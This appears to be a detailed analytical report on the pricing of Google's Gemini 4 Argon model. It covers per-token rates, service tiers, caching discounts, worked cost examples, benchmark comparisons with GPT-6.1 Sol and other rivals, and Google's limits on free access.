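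Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists all of these figures except the $22 for output on a non-global endpoint. It gives the global price of $20 there, almost certainly a typing error, because every other non-global price for Argon on the page is 10% higher than the global one. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives the price as $22. Google's notice of 1 December, reproduced by Releasebot, confirms the ordinary Gemini API rates of $4, $20 and 20 cents.

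An endpoint is the address to which a program sends its requests. Since July 2026, Google has charged 10% more per token for using a non-global endpoint. A company that has to keep its data in a particular part of the world would need one, because Google can process requests to the global endpoint wherever it has room. Large customers may recover some of the extra charge through the discounts Google Cloud offers to companies that commit to a certain level of spending.

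Argon's input price is the same for text, images, video and audio. Puter points out that on some older Gemini models, audio costs twice as much as text.

Argon also has no surcharge for long prompts, so a 900,000-token prompt costs $3.60, nine times as much as a 100,000-token prompt. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google doubles the input price to $4 and raises the output price from $12 to $18 for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. A footnote on Google Cloud's page mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens, but the page lists no such rate for any Gemini 4 model.

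From December, 3.1 Pro is cheaper than Argon on both input and output for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts, input costs $4 per million tokens on both models, and 3.1 Pro is cheaper only on output. Its cached input then costs 40 cents per million, twice Argon's rate, so Argon could be cheaper for an agent that keeps rereading a very long document. Puter wrote in October that 3.1 Pro would be cheaper on both input and output at any prompt length, but that is right only up to 200,000 tokens.

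### The service tiers

Most programs use the ordinary tier, where they send a request and get the answer as soon as the model generates it.

The batch tier costs half as much. A program submits many requests together and collects the results within about 24 hours. This suits work that isn't urgent, such as sorting 50,000 old customer complaints by subject.

The flex tier costs the same as batch, but the program sends requests one at a time and waits for each answer, typically one to 15 minutes. Developers can move a slow background job to flex without redesigning the program to collect results later. Google introduced the flex and priority tiers on 1 April 2026.

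The priority tier is for requests that can't wait, such as a fraud check while a customer stands at the till. The news site Parameter reported in April that priority would cost 75% to 100% more than the ordinary tier. For Argon, it costs 80% more.

All the rates doubled together, so batch and flex now cost what the ordinary tier cost in October and November. A developer who can wait for results can still use Argon for $2 and $10.

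Agents can't always take advantage of this. An agent usually needs the result of one call before it can make the next, so a job of 20 calls could take 20 days in the batch tier if Google used the full 24 hours each time. In the flex tier, the same job would take five hours if every call took 15 minutes. That may be acceptable overnight, but not for a programmer waiting to see whether a bug is fixed. Batch works better for a company with thousands of separate documents to summarize, because those requests don't depend on each other.

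### How caching works

When a model reads a prompt, it computes a large set of numbers for each token and uses them to process the tokens that follow. Computing these numbers is most of the work of reading a prompt. Google's servers can cache them for a while after the request ends. If another request starts with the same text, the servers load the stored numbers and the model processes only the new part. The model still generates a new answer each time, because the cache doesn't hold finished answers, and Google charges the full output price for it.

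To qualify for the discount, a request must match the earlier one from the first token. The numbers stored for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a change near the top makes the stored numbers for everything below it useless. If a program puts the current time on the first line of every prompt, above a 100,000-token manual, the developer pays full price for the manual on each call because the time has changed. If the developer moves the time to the end, the manual can qualify. For the same reason, instructions and documents that stay the same should come first, and the user's question last.

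An agent's instructions and tool descriptions normally come at the start of the prompt, so if a developer changes them during a job, the rest of the conversation no longer matches the cache. On 3 December, Google introduced a way to change them without losing the cache, but it listed only Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen as supported. A developer who gives an Argon agent a new tool halfway through a job will probably pay full price for the next call.

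The cached text also has to be recent enough that Google's servers still hold it, and very short prompts may not qualify. Because Argon's caching is automatic, developers can't reserve space for a document or choose how long Google keeps it. They can't count on the discount for any particular request, but they pay nothing for storage.

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, where developers can set up a cache themselves, Google charges $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Puter notes that this is more than reading the same text twice at the full price of $2. Google Cloud also plans to charge 25% more than the normal input price for putting text into the cache on Neon and Hydrogen, starting on 12 January 2027. It lists no such charge for Argon, which will have left the API by then.

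The discount matters most for agents because they resend the same text so often. A coding agent might make one call to read a file, another to run a test and a third to correct a line, and all three would include the same instructions and much of the same code. By the end of the job, the agent can have sent many times more repeated text than new text.

Puter reports that rereading cached input costs 5% of the normal input price on Argon, half the 10% rate on most Gemini models.

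### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls to Argon to fix a fault in a small company's booking system. Each request contains the same 100,000 tokens of context (the agent's instructions and the system's code) and 2,000 tokens of new input, such as a test result. Argon generates 3,000 output tokens in response, including thinking tokens.

Without caching, each call has 102,000 input tokens. The whole job has 2,040,000, which cost $4.08 at the introductory price of $2 per million. The 60,000 output tokens cost $0.60 at $10 per million, bringing the total to $4.68.

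With caching, the agent pays the full price for the context only once. In the other 19 calls it pays the cached rate:

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost at introductory prices | Cost at standard prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, first call | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Context, 19 later calls | 1,900,000 | $0.19 | $0.38 |
| New input, 20 calls | 40,000 | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Output, 20 calls | 60,000 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
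| Total | 2,100,000 | $1.07 | $2.14 |

There is no storage fee to add. At standard prices, the job costs $9.36 without caching and $2.14 with it.

Caching reduces the bill by 77%. This is less than the 95% discount on cached input because the first reading of the context, the new input and the output are all charged at full price. If the discount on cached input were 90%, as on most Gemini models, the job would cost $2.52.

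The total is $2.14 only if caching works in all 19 later calls. Each time it fails, the context costs 40 cents instead of 2 cents, so five failures would raise the bill to $4.04. If a job's cost jumps like this from one day to the next, something near the start of the prompt may have changed.

The example also assumes that the context stays the same size, but it usually grows because the agent adds each new input and output to the history it sends with the next call. If the agent in this example kept everything, it would send 2,990,000 input tokens in total, and the job would cost $13.16 at standard prices without caching. With caching, it would cost about $2.55, assuming the full input price applies to each of Argon's outputs the first time the agent sends it back. The growing history adds $3.80 to the cost without caching, but only about 40 cents with caching.

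Service tiers change these totals in proportion. In the priority tier, the cached job would cost $3.85. In the flex tier it would cost $1.07, the same as at introductory prices, but only if Google's servers kept the context while the agent waited for its answers. Without caching, the flex bill would be $4.68, more than twice the cost of the ordinary tier with caching. Developers who move an agent to flex to save money may want to check that they still get the cached rate.

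### What thinking tokens add

Now suppose the fault is harder to find, so Argon reasons for longer and generates 6,000 output tokens per call instead of 3,000. The visible answers stay the same length.

| | 3,000 output tokens per call | 6,000 output tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory prices, no caching | $4.68 | $5.28 |
| Introductory prices, with caching | $1.07 | $1.67 |
| Standard prices, no caching | $9.36 | $10.56 |
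| Standard prices, with caching | $2.14 | $3.34 |

At standard prices, the extra reasoning costs $1.20 with or without caching. It raises the uncached bill by 13% and the cached bill by 56%, because the rest of the cached job costs much less.

Once caching works, developers can save more by reducing the output than by shortening the context. Generating 2,000 output tokens per call instead of 3,000 would cut the cost of the job by 40 cents, while rereading the 100,000-token context 19 times costs 38 cents.

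With each answer, Google returns the number of thinking tokens the request used. Developers can set a maximum number of output tokens, but if it is too low, the model may run out before it finishes its answer.

All the rates doubled, so a job with the same number of tokens of each kind costs exactly twice as much as before, regardless of how many are thinking tokens. Faisal argues that the increase hit developers harder than the headline rates suggest because Google bills thinking tokens as output, but Google already did so before December.

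In Faisal's example, a coding agent's call with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens cost 9 cents in November and costs 18 cents now. He also estimates that a team making 10,000 such calls a month would pay about $2,280, or $3,880 if the output doubled. The $1,600 difference implies about 8,000 output tokens per call, so the monthly figures must be for a larger call than the one in his example.

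### What other kinds of work cost

Puter has estimated the number of tokens in several common workloads. At Argon's rates, without caching, they would cost:

| Workload | Input tokens | Output tokens | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 30 articles | 60,000 | 120,000 | $1.32 | $2.64 |
| Summarizing 100 PDF documents | 2 million | 50,000 | $4.50 | $9.00 |
| Customer service chatbot, 1,000 conversations | 9.6 million | 2 million | $39.20 | $78.40 |
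| App with 500 users, 30 messages each | 15 million | 4.5 million | $75 | $150 |

Each document costs 9 cents to summarize. Almost all of that is for input, and caching would not help much because every document is different. The summaries don't depend on each other, so they could run on the batch tier, which would bring the price back down to $4.50.

For the articles, output makes up about 90% of the cost. Puter included thinking tokens in that estimate but did not mention them for the chatbot, where it allowed only 250 output tokens per message. That would be enough for a short reply with little or no reasoning. If Argon also generated 1,000 thinking tokens for each of the chatbot's 8,000 messages, they would add $160 and roughly triple the bill to $238.40. A company considering Argon for customer service would get a better cost estimate by testing it on a few hundred real questions than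 by relying on the length of the replies.

Such a company might also not need Argon for every message. Puter's main advice for saving money is to send most requests to a Flash model and only the hard ones to a more expensive model. If the chatbot sent one message in ten to Argon, and those messages were average in length, Argon's share of the bill would fall from $78.40 to $7.84. The company would still need a reliable way to recognize the hard questions.

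### Searches, tools and failed requests

If a developer lets Argon use Google Search, Google charges for the searches separately from tokens. The first 5,000 searches a month are free, and after that the price is $14 per thousand. The free searches are shared among all the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models a customer uses.

Each search beyond the free allowance costs 1.4 cents, as much as 3,500 input tokens. Google charges for every search, and Argon may run several to answer one request. If the agent in the worked example had used up its allowance and ran three searches in each of its 20 calls, the 60 searches would add 84 cents to the $2.14 for tokens. Google does not charge for the text that the searches add to the prompt.

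According to Puter, when a developer gives the model a web address to read, Google charges no fee for opening the page but bills its contents as input tokens. Google also charges no separate fee when a Gemini model writes and runs code. It bills the code and its results as output, then as input if the model uses them again while reasoning.

Google Cloud normally charges only for successful requests, but on 13 November it made an exception for very long answers. If a Gemini 4 model has generated more than about 32,000 tokens when the connection times out, the customer pays for the tokens it can still retrieve. An Argon answer that broke off after 100,000 tokens could cost $2. Developers who request very long answers can reduce this risk by making sure their own program doesn't stop waiting too soon.

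Google also added two features in November that can reduce the amount of input. Since 18 November, developers can select particular pages of a document, worksheets of a spreadsheet or parts of a recording, and pay only for those. The next day, Google released a preview of a feature for agents with many tools. It lets the model look up the tools it needs, so the program doesn't have to send a description of every tool with every request. This feature works with all Gemini 4 models, including Argon.

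### How the introductory price ended

Google had not confirmed an end date for the discount when it unveiled Argon on 30 September. At the general release on 13 October, it named 30 November as the last day, so paying customers knew from the start that the price would rise. Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) reported on 14 October that the price would double in December.

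Google Cloud gave the discount by returning half of what customers spent on the model as credit, which lowered the effective price to $2 and $10. The charge and the credit may appear separately, which could matter to a company's accountants. Google Cloud did not offer the discount on Argon Cyber Permissive, presumably the version without cyber guardrails that it provides to Fairwind members, so that version still cost $4 and $20 in November.

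On 1 December, Google doubled the price of Argon and Carbon in every service tier, only three weeks after Carbon went on sale. It kept the prices of Neon and Hydrogen the same. Neon costs $3 for input and $15 for output, which was 50% more per token than Argon when Neon came out on 18 November, but has been 25% less since 1 December. With the same number of tokens, the cached job in the worked example would cost about $1.61 on Neon.

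Google gave no reason for the increase except that the introductory period had ended. It has made the same kind of offer for smaller models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are all half price until their rates double on 1 January 2027. Google probably hopes developers will build products on a new model while it is cheap and stay when the price goes up. But it launched Neon and Hydrogen without such a discount.

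It is not yet clear how customers have responded. Those who budgeted around the October prices had seven weeks to prepare. They can now pay twice as much, switch to a cheaper model, or use the flex or batch tier and wait longer for results. In its 1 December notice, Google pointed developers to Neon for faster answers and lower spending on tokens.

Google advises developers to check the thinking level, the maximum number of output tokens, and how long their program waits for an answer before the switch to Carbon on 15 December. In the worked example, the cached job would cost $3.34 instead of $2.14 at the same list prices if Carbon used twice as many output tokens as Argon.

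## Was Argon as cheap as GPT-6.1 Sol and other rivals?

Argon had the same token prices as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol until 30 November 2026, but it cost more to use. In a September test by Artificial Analysis, Argon cost about 2.7 times as much per task as Sol on average, and their overall scores were one point apart. Since 1 December, Argon has also cost twice as much per token as Sol. Google's Neon now scores higher than Argon and costs less per task. Argon's main remaining advantage is that it usually declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

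### The match in list prices

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day before Google unveiled Argon. Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra, the most capable model in OpenAI's range. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the company listed Sol at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 for input and $50 for output. That made Sol's rates identical to Argon's introductory ones:

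| Price per million tokens | Argon until 30 November | GPT-6.1 Sol | Argon since 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Output | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

The two companies also gave the same discount on cached input. OpenAI had just raised its discount from 90% to 95%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Google, which gave 90% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave 95% on Argon. Google may have matched OpenAI on purpose. It had a week to respond to the $2 and $10 rates, which OpenAI had already charged for GPT-6 Sol, but only a day to respond to the new cached rate.

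Ordinary customers paid the same for Argon as for GPT-6.1 Sol for seven weeks, from Argon's general release on 13 October to the end of November. Argon now costs twice as much as Sol on all three rates.

OpenAI presented $2 and $10 as GPT-6.1 Sol's standard rates and gave no end date, though it did not promise to keep them permanently. In late November, *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for developers, still showed GPT-6.1 Sol at those rates, along with its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. By contrast, OpenAI described the price of an older model on the list, GPT-5.6 Sol, as promotional until 30 November, the day Argon's discount ended. A customer could therefore reasonably treat GPT-6.1 Sol's price as the normal one.

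A Google spokesperson told The Register that Argon's increase was the planned end of a temporary discount, according to Estadão's *Google dobra preços de API do Gemini 4 Carbon e Argon*. But Alan Lui, a market analyst, told The Register that most of the AI price changes he had recorded this year were cuts. OpenAI, for instance, halved the price of Sol between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

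### Where the prices differed in October

Some less prominent charges differed even while the main rates matched. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to put text into Sol's cache for 30 minutes, or $5 for 12 hours. Argon has no such charge. If OpenAI's $2.50 replaces the ordinary $2 for input, the 20-call coding job that cost $1.07 with Argon at introductory prices would have cost $1.12 with the same number of tokens on Sol. The difference would be larger for a program that often cached new documents and reused each of them only once or twice.

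Very long prompts probably made a bigger difference. *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) found that Sol cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most prompts, but only about 6% less once the input passed 272,000 tokens. That fits OpenAI's long-prompt rates for GPT-6 Sol, which were $4 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If GPT-6.1 Sol had the same rates, a 300,000-token prompt with a 5,000-token answer would have cost about $1.28. Google adds no surcharge for long prompts, so the same request cost 65 cents with Argon in October and costs $1.30 now. For prompts containing whole books or large collections of code, Argon may therefore have been half the price of Sol during the introductory period and about the same price since. OpenAI's list from late November shows no separate rates for long prompts, so it may have dropped the surcharge by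 then.

OpenAI also charges $10 per thousand web searches and bills the text they return as input. Google charges $14 per thousand after the free monthly allowance but doesn't charge for the text. At Sol's input price, the 0.4-cent difference per search pays for 2,000 tokens, so OpenAI's searches are cheaper only when they return fewer than 2,000 tokens.

### Why equal token prices don't mean equal bills

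A customer's bill depends on how many tokens a model uses and the price of each one. In the coding job above, the agent made 20 calls to fix a fault. If another model with the same prices found the fault in eight calls of the same size, the job would cost 54 cents instead of $1.07. Shorter reasoning before each answer can also lower the bill. Because companies divide text into tokens in different ways, the same contract may have a different token count on Sol than on Argon.

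Token prices alone don't determine what a task costs. OpenAI charged the same input and output prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol generated 10% to 30% more output tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests. Yet it cost 31% less per task, at $0.72 instead of $1.05. The price of cached input had halved, so either rereading old text had made up a large part of GPT-6 Sol's cost or GPT-6.1 Sol read less text.

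A low token price can also exaggerate the saving. GPT-6.1 Terra, another OpenAI model, costs half as much per token as Sol. Aleinikov's *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol* (2026) reports that Terra used twice as many tokens in independent tests but still cost 44% less per task. If Terra had used twice as many tokens of every kind, it would have saved nothing. Presumably it generated twice as much output but processed about the same amount of input, which made up most of the bill.

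### The September test

Artificial Analysis tested Argon before its general release and published the results on 30 September. It used version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, which combined ten evaluations. In some, the model worked as an agent, for example writing code, carrying out steps in business software or preparing office documents. Others tested physics, factual knowledge, or reasoning about long texts and professional documents.

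Artificial Analysis calculated the cost per task by adding up the charges for input, cached input, writing to the cache, reasoning and answers in each evaluation, then dividing each total by the number of tasks. It averaged the results, weighting each evaluation as in the overall score, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. The cost covers all the calls that a model made to complete a task. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, which Google called "high" and OpenAI called "max".

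| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon at introductory prices | 53 | $1.99 | 62,000 |
| Argon at standard prices | 53 | $3.98 | 62,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 | Unconfirmed |

Argon cost about $1.99 per task at its introductory price in October. At the standard price it now costs $3.98, about five and a half times Sol's $0.72. Artificial Analysis put Argon's introductory cost at 2.7 times Sol's, which implies about $0.74 for Sol, negligibly different from the $0.72 it had published a day earlier.

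While the discount lasted, Argon matched Astra's score and cost about 40% less per task. Google's token prices were 80% lower than OpenAI's for input and output and 90% lower for cached input, but Argon used more tokens, which offset much of the difference. After the discount ended, Argon cost about 1.2 times as much per task as Astra, although its token prices were still less than half as high.

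Argon cost $1.99 per task, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored six points higher than that model's 47. GPT-6.1 Sol offered almost as large a gain over GPT-5.6 Sol for about a third of the price.

### How much of the cost was output?

Artificial Analysis used the same weights to average output tokens and costs, so output's share of each total can be estimated. Argon's 62,000 output tokens cost $0.62 at the introductory rate of $10 per million, or 31% of its $1.99 total. The other $1.37 was for input, including cached input. Astra's 27,000 output tokens cost $1.35 at $50 per million, or 41% of its $3.26 total. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded and the firm may have treated repeated runs differently in the two averages.

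Long reasoning therefore can't be the only reason Argon cost more. Even without any output, Argon would have cost $1.37 per task, nearly twice Sol's total cost. Since both models have the same prices for input and cached input, Argon must have read more text than Sol or received the cached rate less often. One possible reason is that Argon took more steps, since an agent resends much of its earlier work with each step.

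Input can make up most of a bill even though it costs less per token, because agents read far more than they write. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens for Astra on a later version of the index, a ratio of about 31 to one. Argon's ratio may have been different. Its $1.37 would have bought about 700,000 input tokens at the full price or 13.7 million at the cached price, and the actual number was presumably in between.

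Artificial Analysis did not state Sol's output tokens per task in its articles on either model. At $10 per million output tokens, Sol's cost of $0.72 per task would cover at most 72,000. If output made up the same share of the cost as it did for Argon or Astra, Sol generated between 22,000 and 30,000 tokens. Based on the Terra figures, the share may be smaller, at about 12%, which would mean about 9,000 tokens. Both rough estimates are less than half of Argon's 62,000.

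Lowering Argon's thinking level would therefore save a developer less than the long answers might suggest. If this halved the output but the model still took the same steps, the cost per task would fall by only about 16%, though it would fall further if the model also took fewer steps.

### How far the results apply to other work

A buyer's costs could be quite different from these averages because Artificial Analysis compared the models at their highest settings, which many customers don't need. In the same version of the index, Astra cost $3.26 per task at its max setting and $0.82 at its lowest, according to Artificial Analysis. In the newer version, Astra scored 57 at max and 52 at medium (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*), and it generated a third as many output tokens at medium. Argon's published result is for its highest level only, so it doesn't show how much a developer could save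 at a lower one.

The weighting also affects the comparison. Argon generated 110 million output tokens over all the tests, 1.8 times Astra's total of about 60 million, but its weighted average per task was 2.3 times Astra's. Argon's extra output was evidently greater in the evaluations where each task counted for more. A company that mainly asked short factual questions might find a smaller difference than one that used agents all day.

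Artificial Analysis also gave Argon an unusually high limit of a million tokens. It used a Gemini API feature that avoids timeouts by pausing a long response and resuming it in another call. A lower limit might have reduced both the cost and the score.

On 27 October the same firm introduced version 5 of the index, with two new evaluations and three upgraded ones. Argon costs $7.68 per task on that version, almost four times the earlier $1.99. Google's price increase accounts for a doubling, and the new set of tests accounts for nearly all the rest.

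Comparisons between models within one version are more useful. In version 5, which used a different set of tasks, Artificial Analysis gave costs at standard prices of $7.68 for Argon and $6.25 for Astra. Argon was therefore still about 1.2 times as expensive, as in the September result. The two models had equal scores in September, but in version 5 Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. By late October, Argon was both weaker on this measure and, without its discount, more expensive.

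### What Argon's buyers got in return

Argon was much less likely than its rivals to make up an answer. AA-Omniscience, one of the ten evaluations in September, asked factual questions and let the model decline to answer. When Argon failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time instead of declining. This figure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, was 51% for Astra and 54% for Sol.

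These percentages can be misleading on their own, because a model that knows less has more chances to admit it. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra 63%. Sol's overall score on the test implies about 62%. For every thousand questions, that works out roughly as follows:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 190 | 180 |
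| GPT-6.1 Sol | 620 | 205 | 175 |

Argon gave about 130 fewer wrong answers than Sol and about 120 fewer correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the models are about equally useful, and their overall scores on the test were within a point of each other. Argon was the better choice when mistakes could do serious harm. For example, a pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction can look it up if the model doesn't know, but may not notice a confident error. Sol was cheaper, and it would also have been the better choice when mistakes did little harm, as in a pub quiz.

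The test measures a model's built-in knowledge, so the difference could be smaller for an agent that searches the web or reads the relevant documents.

Artificial Analysis also ranked Argon first in AutomationBench-AA, a test of multistep work in business software, with a score of 78%, seven points more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a test of coding and other command-line work, Argon scored 57%, just behind Astra at 59%. Google's previous model of this class, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4% on the same test. Customers staying with Google for other reasons therefore got a large improvement, even if Sol offered better value.

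In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Argon met 65% of the listed requirements, the highest share the firm had recorded, but it got lower ratings for the quality of its analysis and presentation. That might not have mattered to a lawyer who wanted a complete list of points, but a consultant who had to send the result to a client would have needed time to edit it.

### Prices and performance in December

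The table compares Argon with its main alternatives at standard prices per million input and output tokens. The scores and costs per task come from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, mostly at each model's highest setting. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Model | Input and output price | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 and $20 | 50 | $7.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 and $20 | 59 in October, 60 in November | $7.76 |
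| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 and $15 | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 and $7.50 | 51 at default, 54 at highest | — |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | At most 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 57 | $6.25 |

Faisal notes that the price increase gave Argon and Carbon the same token prices as Claude Opus 5.5. Equal token prices again led to different bills, but this time Argon was cheaper, with Opus costing about 31% more per task. Opus generated 173,000 output tokens on average, while Carbon, which cost almost the same per task as Argon, generated 123,000. Carbon ranked first with a score of 59 when Artificial Analysis published the comparison, so Opus scored no higher than that.

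Carbon costs only 8 cents more per task than Argon, so any extra thinking tokens, which Google had warned about, added little to the average bill. Carbon also scores at least nine points higher. Most customers whose requests Google redirects on 15 December should therefore get better results for about the same money, although some jobs could cost more.

Neon is a better buy than Argon or Carbon for most demanding work. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at its highest setting, "xhigh", cost 17% less per task than Carbon, because its lower token price more than offset its use of about 15% more output tokens. It was also faster, averaging 21 minutes per task instead of 36. One setting down, Neon matched Carbon's score at less than half the cost, or under $3.88 per task. A developer who switched from Argon to Neon at that setting could therefore cut the bill roughly in half and get a model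 that scores about ten points higher.

This choice was less clear in November, when Argon's introductory price brought its cost per task down to $3.84, well below Neon's $6.44 at the highest setting. But Carbon was also half price by then, at $3.88, so there was already little reason to choose Argon for difficult work.

For simpler work, Hydrogen probably costs much less than Argon. Its tokens are 62.5% cheaper, so it would have to use about 2.7 times as many of each kind to cost as much. The index scores Google published for Hydrogen are slightly higher than Argon's. The size of the saving can't be known without a cost per task, and the September test is a good reason not to estimate it from token prices alone.

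GPT-6.2 Sol has the same price as its predecessor. Leaving aside OpenAI's fee for writing to the cache, it would cost as much as Argon only if it used twice as many tokens. According to a summary on Artificial Analysis's site, the two GPT-6.2 models, Sol and Astra, make up most of its cost frontier, the set of models whose scores no cheaper model matches or beats. This suggests that GPT-6.2 Sol is good value, but the summary doesn't give each model's share of the frontier.

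### When Argon still makes sense

Argon is a poor choice for almost any new product. It will leave the API and AI Studio's list of models on 15 December, according to Estadão, so a developer who started with it now would have to retest the product on another model within days.

A company that already uses Argon has a better reason to keep it until then. If its program works well, a hurried move in the first week of December might cause more trouble than the higher price. Meanwhile, the company can run the same sample of real jobs on Carbon, Neon and a cheaper model, and compare the total bills and the number of usable results.

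Argon could also suit a single large job in which errors are costly and blanks are acceptable. In the updated version of AA-Omniscience, its hallucination rate was 4%, the lowest of any model. Carbon's was 11%, and Opus's and Astra's were both 50%. Suppose a publisher wants to check 20,000 factual statements before 15 December and has staff to look up whatever the model can't answer. If the statements were as hard as the benchmark questions, Argon would get about 420 wrong and leave nearly 10,000 for the staff, while Carbon would get about 920 wrong and leave about 7,500. Choosing Argon would avoid about 500 errors, but the staff would have to look up about 2,500 more statements, or five for each error avoided.

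## Does the lack of free access limit Argon's reach?

The lack of free access almost certainly kept most Gemini app users from trying Argon, since probably only a small share of the app's more than one billion monthly users have AI Pro or AI Ultra. It affected developers less, because a test through the paid API cost between a few cents and a few dollars. A month after Argon's general release, free users also got some access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which scores about the same as Argon on the Artificial Analysis index.

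### Who made the criticism

Few writers have criticized Argon itself for its lack of free access. The clearest example is *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada* (Quintet, 2026), an article on the news site iPhone in Canada. "For everyday users, there's a catch," Quintet wrote on the day of the general release. The catch was that Argon required AI Pro or AI Ultra and Google had announced no free access. Quintet didn't predict how many people this would deter.

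On the same day, Oberoi wrote that Google was finally bringing Argon to "everyday users", and mentioned the same two subscriptions. Oberoi was comparing the release with the preview for cybersecurity partners, while Quintet was thinking of people who use Gemini without paying.

Google did not mention payment in the page title or search-result summary of Kavukcuoglu's 13 October post. It used the phrase "available for everyone" in the title and promised access to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" in the summary.

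Other critics wrote about a change Google made just before Argon's release. On 5 October, The News International's *Google to downgrading Gemini for free, AI Plus users* (2026) described Google as pulling its newer models away from "the people who pay least for them". Mehta's *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (2026) also called the change a downgrade. These articles support a broader complaint about how Google treats free users, but they contain no figures on Argon's use.

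### What free users got instead

Google took its better models away from free users of the app four days before it opened Argon to subscribers. Until then, people without a plan could choose Flash and Pro models, within limits. Moon (2026) reported in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* that they would lose both on that date. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* gives people without a plan only Flash-Lite, the company's smallest and cheapest class of Gemini model.

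AI Plus subscribers kept Flash but lost Pro. Mehta and The News International gave 9 October as the date of this change, but Google set that date only for people without a plan and said it would email AI Plus subscribers about theirs.

Google didn't specify in its notice which version of Flash-Lite free users would get. Mehta named 3.1, while the news site 9to5Google named 3.5. Either way, free users had a model from the bottom of Google's range in the weeks when subscribers had Argon.

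Free users also lost the ability to choose a model. Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels* that "Auto" was now the only option on their menu. At the same time, Google gave everyone a setting for how much effort the model puts into its reasoning, so free users could request more thinking on a difficult question but couldn't switch to a better model.

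Developers on the free API tier could still use Flash models, which Google had just removed from the free version of its app.

Since then, one of the four Gemini 4 models has reached people who don't pay:

| Model | Opened to ordinary customers | Free plan of the app | Free API tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | No | No |
| Carbon | 10 November | No | No |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Yes, when the app selects it | Yes |
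| Neon | 18 November | No | No |

Rojas quotes Google as saying that Hydrogen would bring "cutting-edge intelligence to everyone", which was closer to the truth than the title of the Argon post. 凤凰网 reports that Google also uses Hydrogen in Search, where it helps interpret queries with several questions or spelling mistakes. In the app, it can draw on a user's files, Gmail and Google Drive.

Hydrogen arrived 30 days after Argon's general release. The two models' similar index scores suggest that free users didn't have to wait long for a comparable model. But Google hasn't said how often the app gives them Hydrogen, so they can't count on getting it.

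Google has not extended free access to its stronger models. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* confirms that Neon isn't on the free API tier. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added Neon to AI Mode on 3 December only for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers.

### How Google treated earlier flagships

Google used to give free users its best general model quickly. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers on 25 March 2025 and began offering it to free users four days later, with lower limits. Free users got Gemini 3 Pro on the day it was released, in November 2025. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the model was available that day across several Google products "so you can use it in your daily life". Everyone could use it in the Gemini app, but only subscribers got it in AI Mode.

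Argon was a real change by that standard. It was in the app for about five weeks, longer than free users had waited for either of those models, and Google replaced it without ever giving them access.

Google had set a precedent for charging in August 2025, when it limited Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to AI Ultra subscribers, who then paid $250 a month. Techzine's *Google launches Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for complex AI reasoning tasks* explains that Deep Think ran several AI agents in parallel on each question, which required much more computing power. But Deep Think was an extra for unusually hard problems, and free users could still use the ordinary 2.5 Pro. In October 2026 they could use neither Argon nor the older Pro model.

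Google had been reducing developers' free access for almost a year. In late 2025, a user complained on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, that the free limit for Gemini Flash had fallen overnight from 250 requests a day to 20. The user said Google had given no warning and accused it of trying to force developers onto the paid tier. With 20 requests, a developer could run the 20-call coding job from the earlier cost example once a day, down from 12 times.

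In March 2026 Google also limited the Pro model in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool, to paying users, and in April it did the same with its Pro models in the API. By October developers had little reason to expect Argon on the free tier, but app users, who could choose a Pro model until the week before, had more reason to be surprised.

### Free access to ChatGPT and Claude

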